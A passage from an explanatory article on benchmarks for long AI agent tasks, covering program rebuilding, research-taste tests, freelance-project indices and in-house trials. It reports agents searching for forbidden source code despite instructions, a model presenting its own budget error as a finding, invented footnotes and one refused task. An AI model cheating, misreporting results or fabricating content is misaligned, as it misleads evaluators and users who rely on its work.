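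The models may also have memorized some of the programs, which are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. But memorization doesn't seem to explain the scores. Epoch screened the programs for evidence that models had memorized them, and models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed on others that showed signs of memorization.

That makes it unlikely that the models were mostly reciting code, but a model that can't reproduce any of the source might still remember how the author divided up the work or which odd cases the program has to handle. The failures on memorized programs are also weaker evidence than they seem. Famous programs probably appear often in training data, but they are probably also large, so a model could fail because of a program's size even if memory helped. Epoch accepts that memorization may contribute to the scores, although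 it expects the ability to carry over to unfamiliar programs. Programs whose source code has never been public would be a better test.

### The same job with less help

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a very similar job with 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The agent again gets a program that it can run but not read. It also gets usage documentation, with any source code and implementation details removed, and sample files that it couldn't reasonably make itself, such as images. It sees no tests, and it has to decide which commands to try. Yang and colleagues compare running the program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command.

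By contrast, *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a full written specification of each of 186 projects but no working copy, and they start from an empty folder. The agent has a lot to build, but E2E-SWE is closer to a fixed benchmark than the other two because the agent doesn't have to discover what the software should do.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench | E2E-SWE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
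| Written material | Documentation describing the program | Documentation on using the program, without implementation details | Specification written to cover everything the tests check |
| Working original | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visible tests | About two-thirds, on average | None | None |
| Limit per attempt | At launch, 1 billion tokens for all but the large programs | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 4 hours and 1,000 turns |
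| Best score | 56% (Claude Opus 4.7, June 2026) | 0% (all nine models, May 2026) | 67.7% (Claude Opus 5, October 2026) |

All three require a program to pass every test, and the number of tests makes a large difference. The median is 38 in E2E-SWE and 770 in ProgramBench. Suppose an agent's program has a 99% chance of passing any given test, independently of the others. Its chances of passing them all are:

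0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68

0.99⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 0.0004

Real tests aren't independent, because one bug often breaks several of them, but the comparison shows how work of the same quality can score well on one benchmark and zero on another. Strictness doesn't explain everything, because Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of ProgramBench's tasks.

Effort may explain more. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task, compared with $251 on gotree. The nine models ended 98.1% of runs themselves, long before most of them had a complete program. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in a single turn. Yang and colleagues conclude that the time and step limits didn't hold the models back, which seems right but doesn't explain why the agents stopped.

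Visible tests may explain why agents persist longer on MirrorCode than on ProgramBench. An agent in MirrorCode can run the example tests and see how many still fail. An agent in ProgramBench can compare its program with the original, but it has to think of each comparison itself and can easily stop once the cases it tried all work. The two benchmarks also use different programs and budgets, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, an agent's persistence depends partly on how easily it can tell that it hasn't finished.

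Ding and colleagues object more generally that a score near zero reflects a model's ability only if the requirements are recoverable and the tests accept any program that meets them. After several rounds of repairs to their own tasks, they had a language model review the failures in 744 attempts. It attributed at least one failure to the task in 3.9% of attempts, and removing those failures would have turned 2.2% of attempts into successes. This is an automated judgement, but it suggests a much lower rate of faulty grading than OpenAI found among the hard problems in SWE-bench Verified.

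ProgramBench answers the first part of the objection well. The agent can run any command that the tests run, and an audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. The agent can therefore work out the requirements, but this doesn't establish that anyone could rebuild the PHP interpreter in six hours.

Current models would probably do better on ProgramBench than the ones Yang and colleagues tested in May. Claude Opus 4.6, the only model in both that study and E2E-SWE, solved none of the ProgramBench tasks and 22.6% of the E2E-SWE tasks. The newer Claude Opus 5 solved about three times as many tasks in E2E-SWE.

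Yang and colleagues also checked for memorization by requiring agents to use a different programming language from the original. If agents relied on remembered code, this requirement should have lowered all their scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored lower, but all three GPT models improved and the rest barely changed. Memory may therefore have helped some models, but it was not a large advantage for all of them.

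Looking up the code is a more direct threat. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of nine language-model judges flagged between 20% and 36% of the tasks attempted by the three stronger models, mostly because the agent had looked for the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so detection is a poor substitute for cutting off internet access. The ProgramBench instructions in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) also include a deterrent, a warning to the agent that a record of any cheating will go on "an online wall of shame".

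### Improving a result with no finish line

Tasks that ask an agent to improve something don't cap the result at the quality of the original, as rebuilding a program does, so the same task can measure agents both worse and better than experts. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a recent example with 100 scientific programs. Agents had up to 12 hours to improve each working program before hidden tests measured the result. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of them, though this count doesn't show by how much.

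*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the size of the advantage in research rather than programming. Its subject is research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn define as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal covers only the last two, since the problem is given.

The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, which are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an example that isn't one of the eight. In the example, the agent has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million for training a small language model. A fixed program trains the model on the selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts unseen text in each language. The instructions define this score exactly, but the agent has to decide what to filter out, how much text to take from each language,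 and which ideas to try first.

The model under test acts as a Researcher and describes an experiment in words. A separate Coder, which is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. It can use its score on a validation set for guidance, but it can't see its score on the test set, which decides the final result. Each run has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 GPU and must end within 120 hours.

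This division is meant to prevent a model that programs well but has poor judgement from scoring well. It could also have handicapped models that reason better when they handle the code themselves, so Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 perform both roles on all eight tasks, and its results were about the same.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure efficiency with a compute multiplier. For a model and an expert who work on the same task, it is:

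M = (computing time the expert needs to reach score s) / (computing time the model needs to reach score s)

Here, s is the final score of whichever run ended lower. That run counts as having used its full 40 hours. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, M is 40/20, or 2. If the model ends lower and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, M is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the runs with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

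Once a model matches the expert's final score, further improvement does not change M. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with a stronger reference, Claude Opus 5, and convert the result using Claude Opus 5's own multiplier against the experts.

The human baselines came from 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each was paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They had the same budget and the same Coder as the models, but couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task.

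Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing time as the expert baseline to reach the same score. This is a harder baseline to beat than an average expert, because it uses the best human attempt on each task, while the model's figure is an average over its runs. Those runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differ enormously between the eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone makes almost no difference.

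The compute multiplier measures speed, which has improved much faster than the quality of the final result. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final score relative to the expert's has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold if scores rise quickly at first and then flatten out, because a slightly better choice of experiments can then save many hours while adding little to the final score.

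Newer models keep making progress for longer. 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. But the people who made the strongest human attempts were more careful about chance. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

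Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify the models' 540 final submissions by how much they departed from published methods, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, and 72% of them combined existing methods, so the tasks may not require invention within 40 hours.

### Whether success on checkable work carries over

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in April 2026 that agents have two advantages on tasks whose results are easy to verify. Developers can train models on such tasks, a point Kapoor and colleagues also make, and an agent can test its work as it goes and correct its mistakes. Success on these tasks is therefore weaker evidence of how well agents do work that is hard to check.

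The second advantage grows with the length of the task. An agent that rebuilds a program can recover from an error made on day two if a test exposes it on day three, and the Claude agents that wrote a C compiler could correct their errors in the same way. An agent that spends three weeks on a business strategy may base all its work on a mistaken assumption from the first morning. On this view, the 14-hour gotree run is good evidence about long jobs with a reliable test, but weak evidence about long jobs in general.

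An alternative explanation is that the tasks are easy to split up and delegate. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced MirrorCode, argued that most of its programs are collections of standard functions with little overall structure. An agent can write these functions one at a time, and its training data contains many examples of each. A toolkit such as gotree, which has more than 40 commands, seems to fit that description fairly well. An interpreter fits it less well, because a change to how it handles variables can affect almost every other part.

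The two explanations have different consequences for ordinary work. Suppose a firm wants agents to rewrite 200 pages of its product manual so that customers find them clearer. The job divides into pages, but no program can tell whether a page has become clearer. Agents should do well here if they succeed because a job divides well. But if they succeed because they can check their work, dividing the job won't help much, since each page is as hard to check as the whole manual.

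Program rebuilding can't easily distinguish between these explanations, because most command-line programs are both easy to test and easy to divide. In ProgramBench, models did best on simple utilities and worst on large systems such as FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, which is consistent with both explanations. The agents' code is slight evidence against the decomposition argument. Among programs that passed at least 75% of their tests, the agents' versions had a median of three files, compared with 15 in the originals, and far fewer functions. The agents may still have thought about the parts separately without organizing the code that way.

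TasteVal is more useful here because its work is harder to split into independent pieces. The Coder already does the part that is easiest to delegate. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time, and a good choice for the tenth depends on what the first nine found. Claude Opus 5.5 still did better than the experts, so decomposition can't be the only reason agents do well on long tasks, though it may explain much of their performance on MirrorCode.

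Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks easy to check. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little random variation. To find out how much easy checking helps, they made versions of four tasks that withhold the validation set and the scoring program. The Researcher is told that a hidden score exists but not how it works, and it gets no feedback on its submissions.

| | Score visible | Score withheld |
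| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

The compute multiplier fell by about half for Claude Opus 5 and by slightly more for Claude Opus 4.5. This is the closest the study comes to directly testing Greenblatt's second advantage, and both falls are in the direction he would expect. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts whose results set the baseline could see their scores.

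When the models had no score, they built their own test in almost every run. Claude Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores were often a poor guide to the real ones. Doing well without a clear measure of success therefore depends partly on constructing a reasonable one, which the newer model seems to do better.

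The gap between the two models is also about as large without the score as with it. Claude Opus 5 was 8 times as efficient as Claude Opus 4.5 on the normal tasks and about 9.5 times as efficient on the altered ones. If models had improved only at work with constant feedback, the gap should have been smaller on the altered tasks. The measured gap was not smaller, though the margins of error are too wide to rule that out. If the altered tasks follow the same trend as the normal ones, removing the score offsets only about three months of progress.

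This evidence is much less relevant to the training advantage, because a model whose score is withheld during a run may still have practised on similar problems with visible scores. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet be training directly for this kind of judgement, though only the developers know whether that is true. If they aren't, the improvement would be a by-product of more general training, which would count somewhat against Greenblatt.

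The altered tasks also hide the score only from the agent. Jaffe and Sherburn could still calculate it afterwards, and the agent knew there was a definite number to improve. An agent that rewrites a product manual has no hidden score to guess, and its employer may not be able to say precisely how good the result is.

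## Tasks taken from real work

An employer can usually decide whether to accept a rewritten manual even without being able to say exactly how good it is. Suppose a firm once paid a writer to rewrite its product manual. An evaluator who has the old manual, the firm's request and the accepted version can give an agent the same job, then judge whether the firm would have accepted the agent's version too, without having to define or measure clarity.

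Past work is a good source of intermediate tasks because the request is as broad as a real employer made it, and the accepted version shows what was good enough. But evaluators have to take the job out of its original setting before they can give it to an agent. The person who originally did the work could call the employer and may have gone through several drafts with them, while an agent in a test usually gets a folder of files and one attempt.

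### Projects that freelancers had already sold

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that people had already completed. The Center for AI Safety, a US organization that warns about the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI collected them (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They advertised on the freelancing website Upwork and bought samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The 358 freelancers they recruited had done an average of 89 earlier jobs and supplied 550 projects, most of which the team rejected during review. A few dozen of the final projects came from elsewhere, including work that the team found online and had permission to use.

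Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the professional's finished work, which serves as the reference. The professionals reported a median time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. A minority of very long projects raised the mean time to 28.9 hours, and some projects cost more than $10,000.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows three of the projects. One is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and the only input file is a recording of the voice-over. Another is a new version of a client's engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one. The designer gets a photo and a table of measurements, and must deliver a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. The third starts with a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and ends with a clean plan, furniture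 layouts and images of a redesigned bathroom.

These briefs make the deliverables clear but leave out much of what would make them good. For example, an agent has to know without being told that a jeweller would look closely at the prongs that hold the stone. Such gaps seem fair by the test of recoverability, because a professional produced acceptable work from the same material. Mazeika and colleagues use this argument to conclude that the brief and files contain enough information. The argument isn't conclusive, because the freelancer may have exchanged messages with the client, which an agent given the same brief can't do.

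Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also leaves out a lot of work that was hard to turn into a test. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 job categories and dropped those that involve physical labour, those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's rank in search engines, and those that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end development (software that runs on a server). This left 43 categories, and the final projects cover 23. The team also removed projects that require dealing with people, such as customer service and tutoring. The support system from the earlier sections would probably be ineligible under both rules, since its builder may need to question staff and much of the result would run on a server.

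Mazeika and colleagues call the remaining projects highly representative of remote knowledge work. That is fair for length, since the average time matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs, but less convincing for content, since 41 of Upwork's 64 categories have no projects.

Scale AI chose freelance jobs because each is complete and self-contained, with a clear brief and price. Before hiring a stranger, a client has to work out how to describe the job. Much of what employees do is never described that fully, because a colleague who already knows the background can start from a single sentence. The index therefore covers jobs in which the client has already done some of the specifying, and choosing different categories of freelance work would not change this.

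### How the automation rate works

Agents receive the brief and the input files, plus a list of the file formats that evaluators can open. People then compare the agent's work with the professional's and give it one of three grades:

1. It satisfies the brief less well than the professional's work or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
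3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's work.

The automation rate is the percentage of projects with a grade of 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design. Asking only whether a client would accept the work catches such failures, but it gives no credit for a nearly finished job.

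A project that took three hours counts as much as one that took a hundred, so Mazeika and colleagues also measure money. "Dollars earned" is the total price of the projects that an agent completed. "Autoflation" is the percentage by which the cost of the whole set falls if the client uses the cheapest successful method for each project:

Autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human price, cheapest successful agent's cost) / Σ human price

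If no agent succeeds, the human price applies. An invented set of three projects shows how far the measures can diverge.

| Project | Freelancer's price | Agent's cost | Would the client accept the agent's work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logo | $100 | $10 | Yes |
| Short report | $200 | $10 | Yes |
| 3D model of a house | $1,000 | $50 | No |

The agent completes two of the three projects, for an automation rate of 67%. It earns $300 of a possible $1,300, or 23%. The cheapest way to complete all three projects costs $10 + $10 + $1,000 = $1,020, so autoflation is about 22%.

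Even that figure is generous, because it leaves out the $50 the client wasted on the house model. A failed attempt has no effect on the formula. The figure also leaves out the time the client spends finding out which of the three results are good, since a real client doesn't know in advance which jobs an agent will fail.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, the commercial product Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the latest ranking, from 10 November 2026, with 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

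| Time | Leading agent | Automation rate | Projects completed, out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before the mid-2026 update | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The project counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages. Mazeika and colleagues planned to score models only on 230 private projects, but the published rates match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so they seem to include the ten public projects too. A developer could have trained a model on those ten, but this would raise its score by at most about four percentage points.

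Some sources give an earlier figure of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to the model when evaluators had results for only 218 projects, of which the model had completed 35. It later completed three of the remaining 22, which lowered the rate to 15.8%.

The rise over the whole year comes from both better models and better working conditions for the agents. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By mid-2026, the limit was $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Each agent also had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip for projects that needed one.

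The new setup also included a second agent, the critic, which inspected the work as a demanding client might. The first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic partly replaces the feedback that a freelancer would get from a client. But it has only the brief and files to go on, so although it can point out a sloppy drawing, it can't detect preferences that they don't mention, such as a client's dislike of serif fonts.

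The most recent jump is harder to explain by working conditions. In the same November ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of 17.9%, less than half that of its successor, Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 has 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 17.1%. Unless Claude Fable 5.2 had a much better setup than the others, most of its lead must come from the model.

The Center for AI Safety says the rate is doubling every three months. That fits the increase so far, from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year, which is about four doublings. But as Welingelichte Kringen points out, the pace can't last, because a percentage can't exceed 100. One more doubling would bring the rate to about 83%.

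Scale Labs analyzed the first agents' failed projects and found poor-quality work in 45.6% of them, incomplete work in 35.7%, and broken, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. Some projects failed in more than one way. Agents did best at audio work, such as separating a voice from music, and at making logos, writing reports and looking up data.

By mid-2026, the faults were harder to spot. Claude Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but its rounded prongs were a shortcut that a professional would notice. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. An evaluator had to open the model to discover this, which is one reason the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tested rated newer agents far too highly.

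The index is also hard for outsiders to assess because information about it is limited. Epoch AI, which makes its own benchmarks and reviews those of other groups, labels its page on the *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info". Readers can inspect only ten of the 240 briefs. The rest are private, which protects the test from contamination.

### Testing agents in the evaluator's own office

An organization that tests agents on its own work, unlike a team that buys projects from strangers, can supply the background an employee would have and knows whether it would use the result. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this in February 2026 with three tasks from his own job. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he argues that benchmark makers have mostly measured what is easy to measure, and that it is worth giving up some rigour to learn about the rest. He chose tasks he expected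 to be hard, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one, and counted the attempt as a success if he would use the result.

| Task | What happened | Ho's forecast for AI success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the interactive web page for an economic model | Claude Code made a working page with wrong figures and missing features | 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from survey results | Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a readable article with so many small faults that Ho would rather start again | 5% by the end of 2026, 50% by late 2028 or early 2029 |
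| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by mid-2028 |

The first task resembles the program-rebuilding benchmarks, because the agent could consult the original page and Ho could compare the two pages' predictions. The economic model has more than 40 parameters and is awkward to solve numerically. The agent's page looked fairly good, but it showed far too little economic growth in the main scenario, so something was wrong in the underlying calculations.

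The article had no such reference for checking tone or emphasis. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data, the survey questions and earlier articles as a guide to style. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the questions. Ho then made about 40 comments over two rounds, as colleagues would on a human draft. The agent fixed some faults and introduced others. Ho finds writing an article much easier than building the web page, but expected AI to master the writing later, partly because developers can't easily measure improvements in writing.

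Moving the article takes Ho about two hours and is mostly tedious. It was the only one of the three tasks in which a mistake could have immediate consequences. At one point, the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with its invented footnotes, to more than 10,000 subscribers. Evaluators who copy a website into a closed environment avoid that danger, but they can't observe how an agent behaves when its actions have real effects.

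Three tasks that one person picked and graded can't support a general estimate. Ho also knew which work came from an AI and was judging a possible replacement. The trial is more useful for describing particular faults. For example, the article failed because of many small errors rather than one large one, which a score of zero out of three wouldn't show.

### Epoch's larger test

Epoch AI expanded Ho's trial into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. For the October 2026 edition, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Epoch AI gave each model roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. The models had one attempt per task and no human help.

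The graders used rubrics based on what Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean 65% of Epoch's work is automated. Epoch would hand over a task only if the result met 100% of the rubric items, and it would have rejected or revised all of these results if an employee had submitted them.

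The missing items also tend to be the difficult ones. In research design, models suggested promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would be misled, no matter how many other rubric items the report met.

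In the graphic design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from, but still crammed its graphic with too much information. An Epoch designer produced something clean and simple. A single style guide rule might not have prevented the crowding, because the designer had to judge what to leave out. Models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgement or learning a pattern from examples. Greenblatt sees two advantages in easily verified tasks, more training and the chance to self-correct. Either or both could explain this difference, and Epoch's test can't separate them.

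Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually makes an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. This automation is stronger evidence of usefulness than any score in the test, because the people who set the standard changed how they work.

Removing the task also affects the results. If it had stayed as a twelfth task with equal weight, and the leaders had got full marks on it, their average would have been about 68%. More importantly, Epoch could no longer have said that it would reject or revise everything. If an organization keeps dropping the tasks that agents master, its test will always consist of work that agents can't do, and low scores will partly reflect that selection. Readers therefore need the list of retired tasks as well as the score.

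### Comparing the freelance and in-house results

Epoch gives partial credit and the Remote Labor Index doesn't, so the 65% from Epoch isn't directly comparable with the same models' freelance results, which were 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. If Epoch had counted only work it would accept without revision, both models would have scored zero.

Zero out of 11 isn't strong evidence that Epoch's tasks are harder. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 had the same chance of success on each of them as on a freelance project, and that the results were independent. The chance that it would fail all 11 is:

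(1 − 0.179)¹¹ ≈ 0.11

So the model would fail them all about one time in nine even if the two kinds of work were equally hard. The same calculation gives about 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, at 41.3%.

A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of the six models tested, including this newer one, met Epoch's standard for employees. If Claude Fable 5.2 failed every task in a set of about the same size, bad luck would be a poor explanation. Epoch's tasks would then probably be harder for agents than typical freelance projects, or its graders stricter than the reasonable client assumed in the index.

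Both are plausible. A freelance client who pays $200 may accept work that is good enough, but Epoch publishes its research under its own name and has a house style to maintain. Its tasks also depend more on background knowledge. A new employee would start with the same context as the agents, but could ask a colleague why the last report left out a certain dataset. Epoch's rule against human help prevents agents from asking such questions or getting the rounds of comments that Ho had allowed. The test therefore measures whether an agent can do the job alone, and an agent could fail it and still be a useful assistant.

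Epoch's results are also hard for outsiders to use. Eleven tasks from a small research organization are weak evidence about work in an accountant's office, and an accountant can't apply Epoch's rubrics. AlphaEval, a benchmark from April 2026, contains 94 tasks based on production requirements at seven companies, and the best configuration scored 64.41. It averages about 13 tasks per company, close to Epoch's eleven. Including more firms reduces the influence of any one firm's taste, but makes it harder for an evaluator to know each firm's unwritten standards as well as Epoch's staff know their own.

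### Professional tasks with checkable answers

Evaluators can also ask professionals to write tasks that resemble their work, instead of collecting finished jobs. These tasks can include some of the clutter of real work that a tidy test lacks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a task in which the agent must decide which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for a digital training programme. The files include information about the staff, along with other company records and unrelated projects. In a task from OpenAI's GDPval, an account manager at a medical equipment firm needs a price quote that follows certain World Health Organization standards, and the agent is expected to find those standards online.

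People who write a task from scratch can also choose a result that a program can check. Agents' Last Exam, released in June 2026, takes this approach with workflows that experts built. Evaluators can rerun such tasks on a new model without hiring a panel, which they can't do with the Remote Labor Index or Epoch's test. However, the approach only works for tasks whose results a program can verify as correct.

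In one task from a different test, AA-AnalystAgent, the agent must work out from expenditure reports how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of that test's questions correctly on all five attempts. Finding the right figure in government spreadsheets is real analyst's work and can be difficult, but an analyst's employer usually wants the figure for a purpose, such as a memo on whether to cut the service. A program can check the figure much more easily than it can judge the memo.

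The figure could still be wrong if, for example, the reports put some transport costs under another heading. A good analyst would tell the employer about this before giving a total. If the task's author has already decided which headings count, the agent fails unless it makes the same choice. A test with one right answer can measure whether an agent finds the usual interpretation, but it gives the agent little reason to mention that another interpretation exists.

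In the latest results on Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost per task, according to an OpenAI comparison reported by IBTimes UK. The scores include partial credit, though, so they don't show how many tasks either model finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Claude Fable 5.2's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had taken over.

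The missing nine are unlikely to explain the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 would have had to score about 75 points higher on them than on the other tasks to bring its average level with GPT-6.2 Astra's:

9 × (extra points needed) = 122 × 5.5, so extra points needed ≈ 75

A ranking on one kind of professional work may not hold for another, though. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on work that a program can grade, but it came out after the November ranking of the Remote Labor Index, so it would be useful to know whether it also leads on the freelance projects.

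### Recording work as it happens

Freelance samples and expert-written tasks both rely on someone describing a finished job or inventing one. The writer already knows which part is difficult, and it is hard to write the request as if they didn't. An organization can avoid this by recording the request before the work begins.

On a software team, an engineer who is about to start a job saves a copy of the code and writes down the broad intention in a sentence or two. The engineer then does the job as usual, however long it takes, and saves the finished version. A language model compares the two versions, expands the short statement into a specification that an agent could work from, and drafts criteria for grading attempts. Someone, ideally the engineer, checks that the specification and criteria make sense. An agent can then start from the original copy, and either a language model or the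 engineer grades the result.

An engineer who has just finished the work is an unusually good judge of the agent's version, because they know which parts were hard and can ask whether it could replace their own. Judging it also takes them much less time than it would take a stranger who had to learn the code first. If each grading takes 5% of the time spent making the task, 20 gradings take as much time as making the task did. The engineer may also notice things that no test covers, such as a change that works today but will be hard to maintain.

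The fuller specification is the weak point, because it can reveal what the engineer had to discover. Suppose an engineer at the support firm writes, "Stop staff from giving customers the wrong refund deadline." The engineer spends two days reading complaints and discovers that the software shows the order date where staff expect the delivery date, then fixes it in an hour. A language model that compares the two versions of the code could easily write this specification: "Show the delivery date on the refund page, and calculate the deadline from it."

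An agent that receives this specification has only the last hour of the job left to do, because the instructions already contain the results of the two days of investigation that made the job difficult. Although the task came from real work and took a person more than two days, it is now about as narrow as fixing a crash on the refund page. Quoting the human time as a measure of the task's difficulty would greatly overstate what the agent had done.

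The evaluator could instead give the agent the original sentence and keep the specification for the judge. The agent would still have to investigate, but this brings back the problem with SWE-bench Verified, where some tests required details no solver could have known. For example, an agent might leave the refund page alone and have the software calculate the deadline and add it to the reply to the customer. That would prevent the mistakes just as well, but would fail a condition that requires the delivery date on the page.

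How vague the task remains therefore depends on what the conditions describe. Both repairs satisfy a condition such as "staff who answer these 50 old enquiries give the right deadline every time", and the condition reveals neither of them. Such a condition takes more thought to write than a list of code changes, because somebody has to separate what the firm wanted from what the engineer happened to do. A language model given only the starting code, a one-sentence aim and the finished code tends to focus on the code changes, so the human check matters more here than anywhere else in the procedure.

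Some work has no clear condition for success. A strategy document or a piece of exploratory research can be good in many ways, and the person who wrote one may be a poor judge of an alternative that reaches the opposite conclusion. Recording the starting point doesn't help much if people can't agree on whether the result is good.

Evaluators can still test part of this ability by making the vague work a step towards a clearer goal, as TasteVal does in AI research. The support firm could give an agent last year's complaints and ask it to revise the manual so that customers contact support less often about the same problems. The agent would have to decide for itself which complaints matter and which pages to rewrite. The firm could then give the old manual to one group of customers and the new manual to another, and count how many in each group ask for help.

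## Grading work that no test suite can check

Comparing two groups of customers would show whether a rewritten manual works, but it would take months and the firm would have to repeat it for every agent. Evaluators usually judge the finished work instead. In algorithmic scoring, a program judges the work, for example by running tests. In holistic grading, a judge decides whether the whole result would be acceptable as it stands. The same work can pass one and fail the other. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from software, because open-source projects have both automated tests and maintainers who decide which changes to accept.

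### What hidden tests check

Hidden tests, which the agent can't see while it works, are easy to repeat, and the agent can't make broken code pass them by confidently describing a repair.

Test suites miss anything that nobody wrote a test for. A program can't easily test whether the documentation is clear or whether the next developer will understand the code. Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI, this is because developers write them to check one particular change, so they don't define what every correct solution must do.

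Benchmark makers have two ways to fix a test that accepts only one function name, as in the `get_annotation` problem. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes the first, in which experts add a list of requirements to the instructions and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect. This makes the test fair but leaves the agent less to decide. In the second, a language model adjusts the tests to fit the names in the agent's code. This keeps the instructions short, but a model that loosens the tests too much could let a faulty solution pass.

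### Code that passed the tests but wasn't ready to merge

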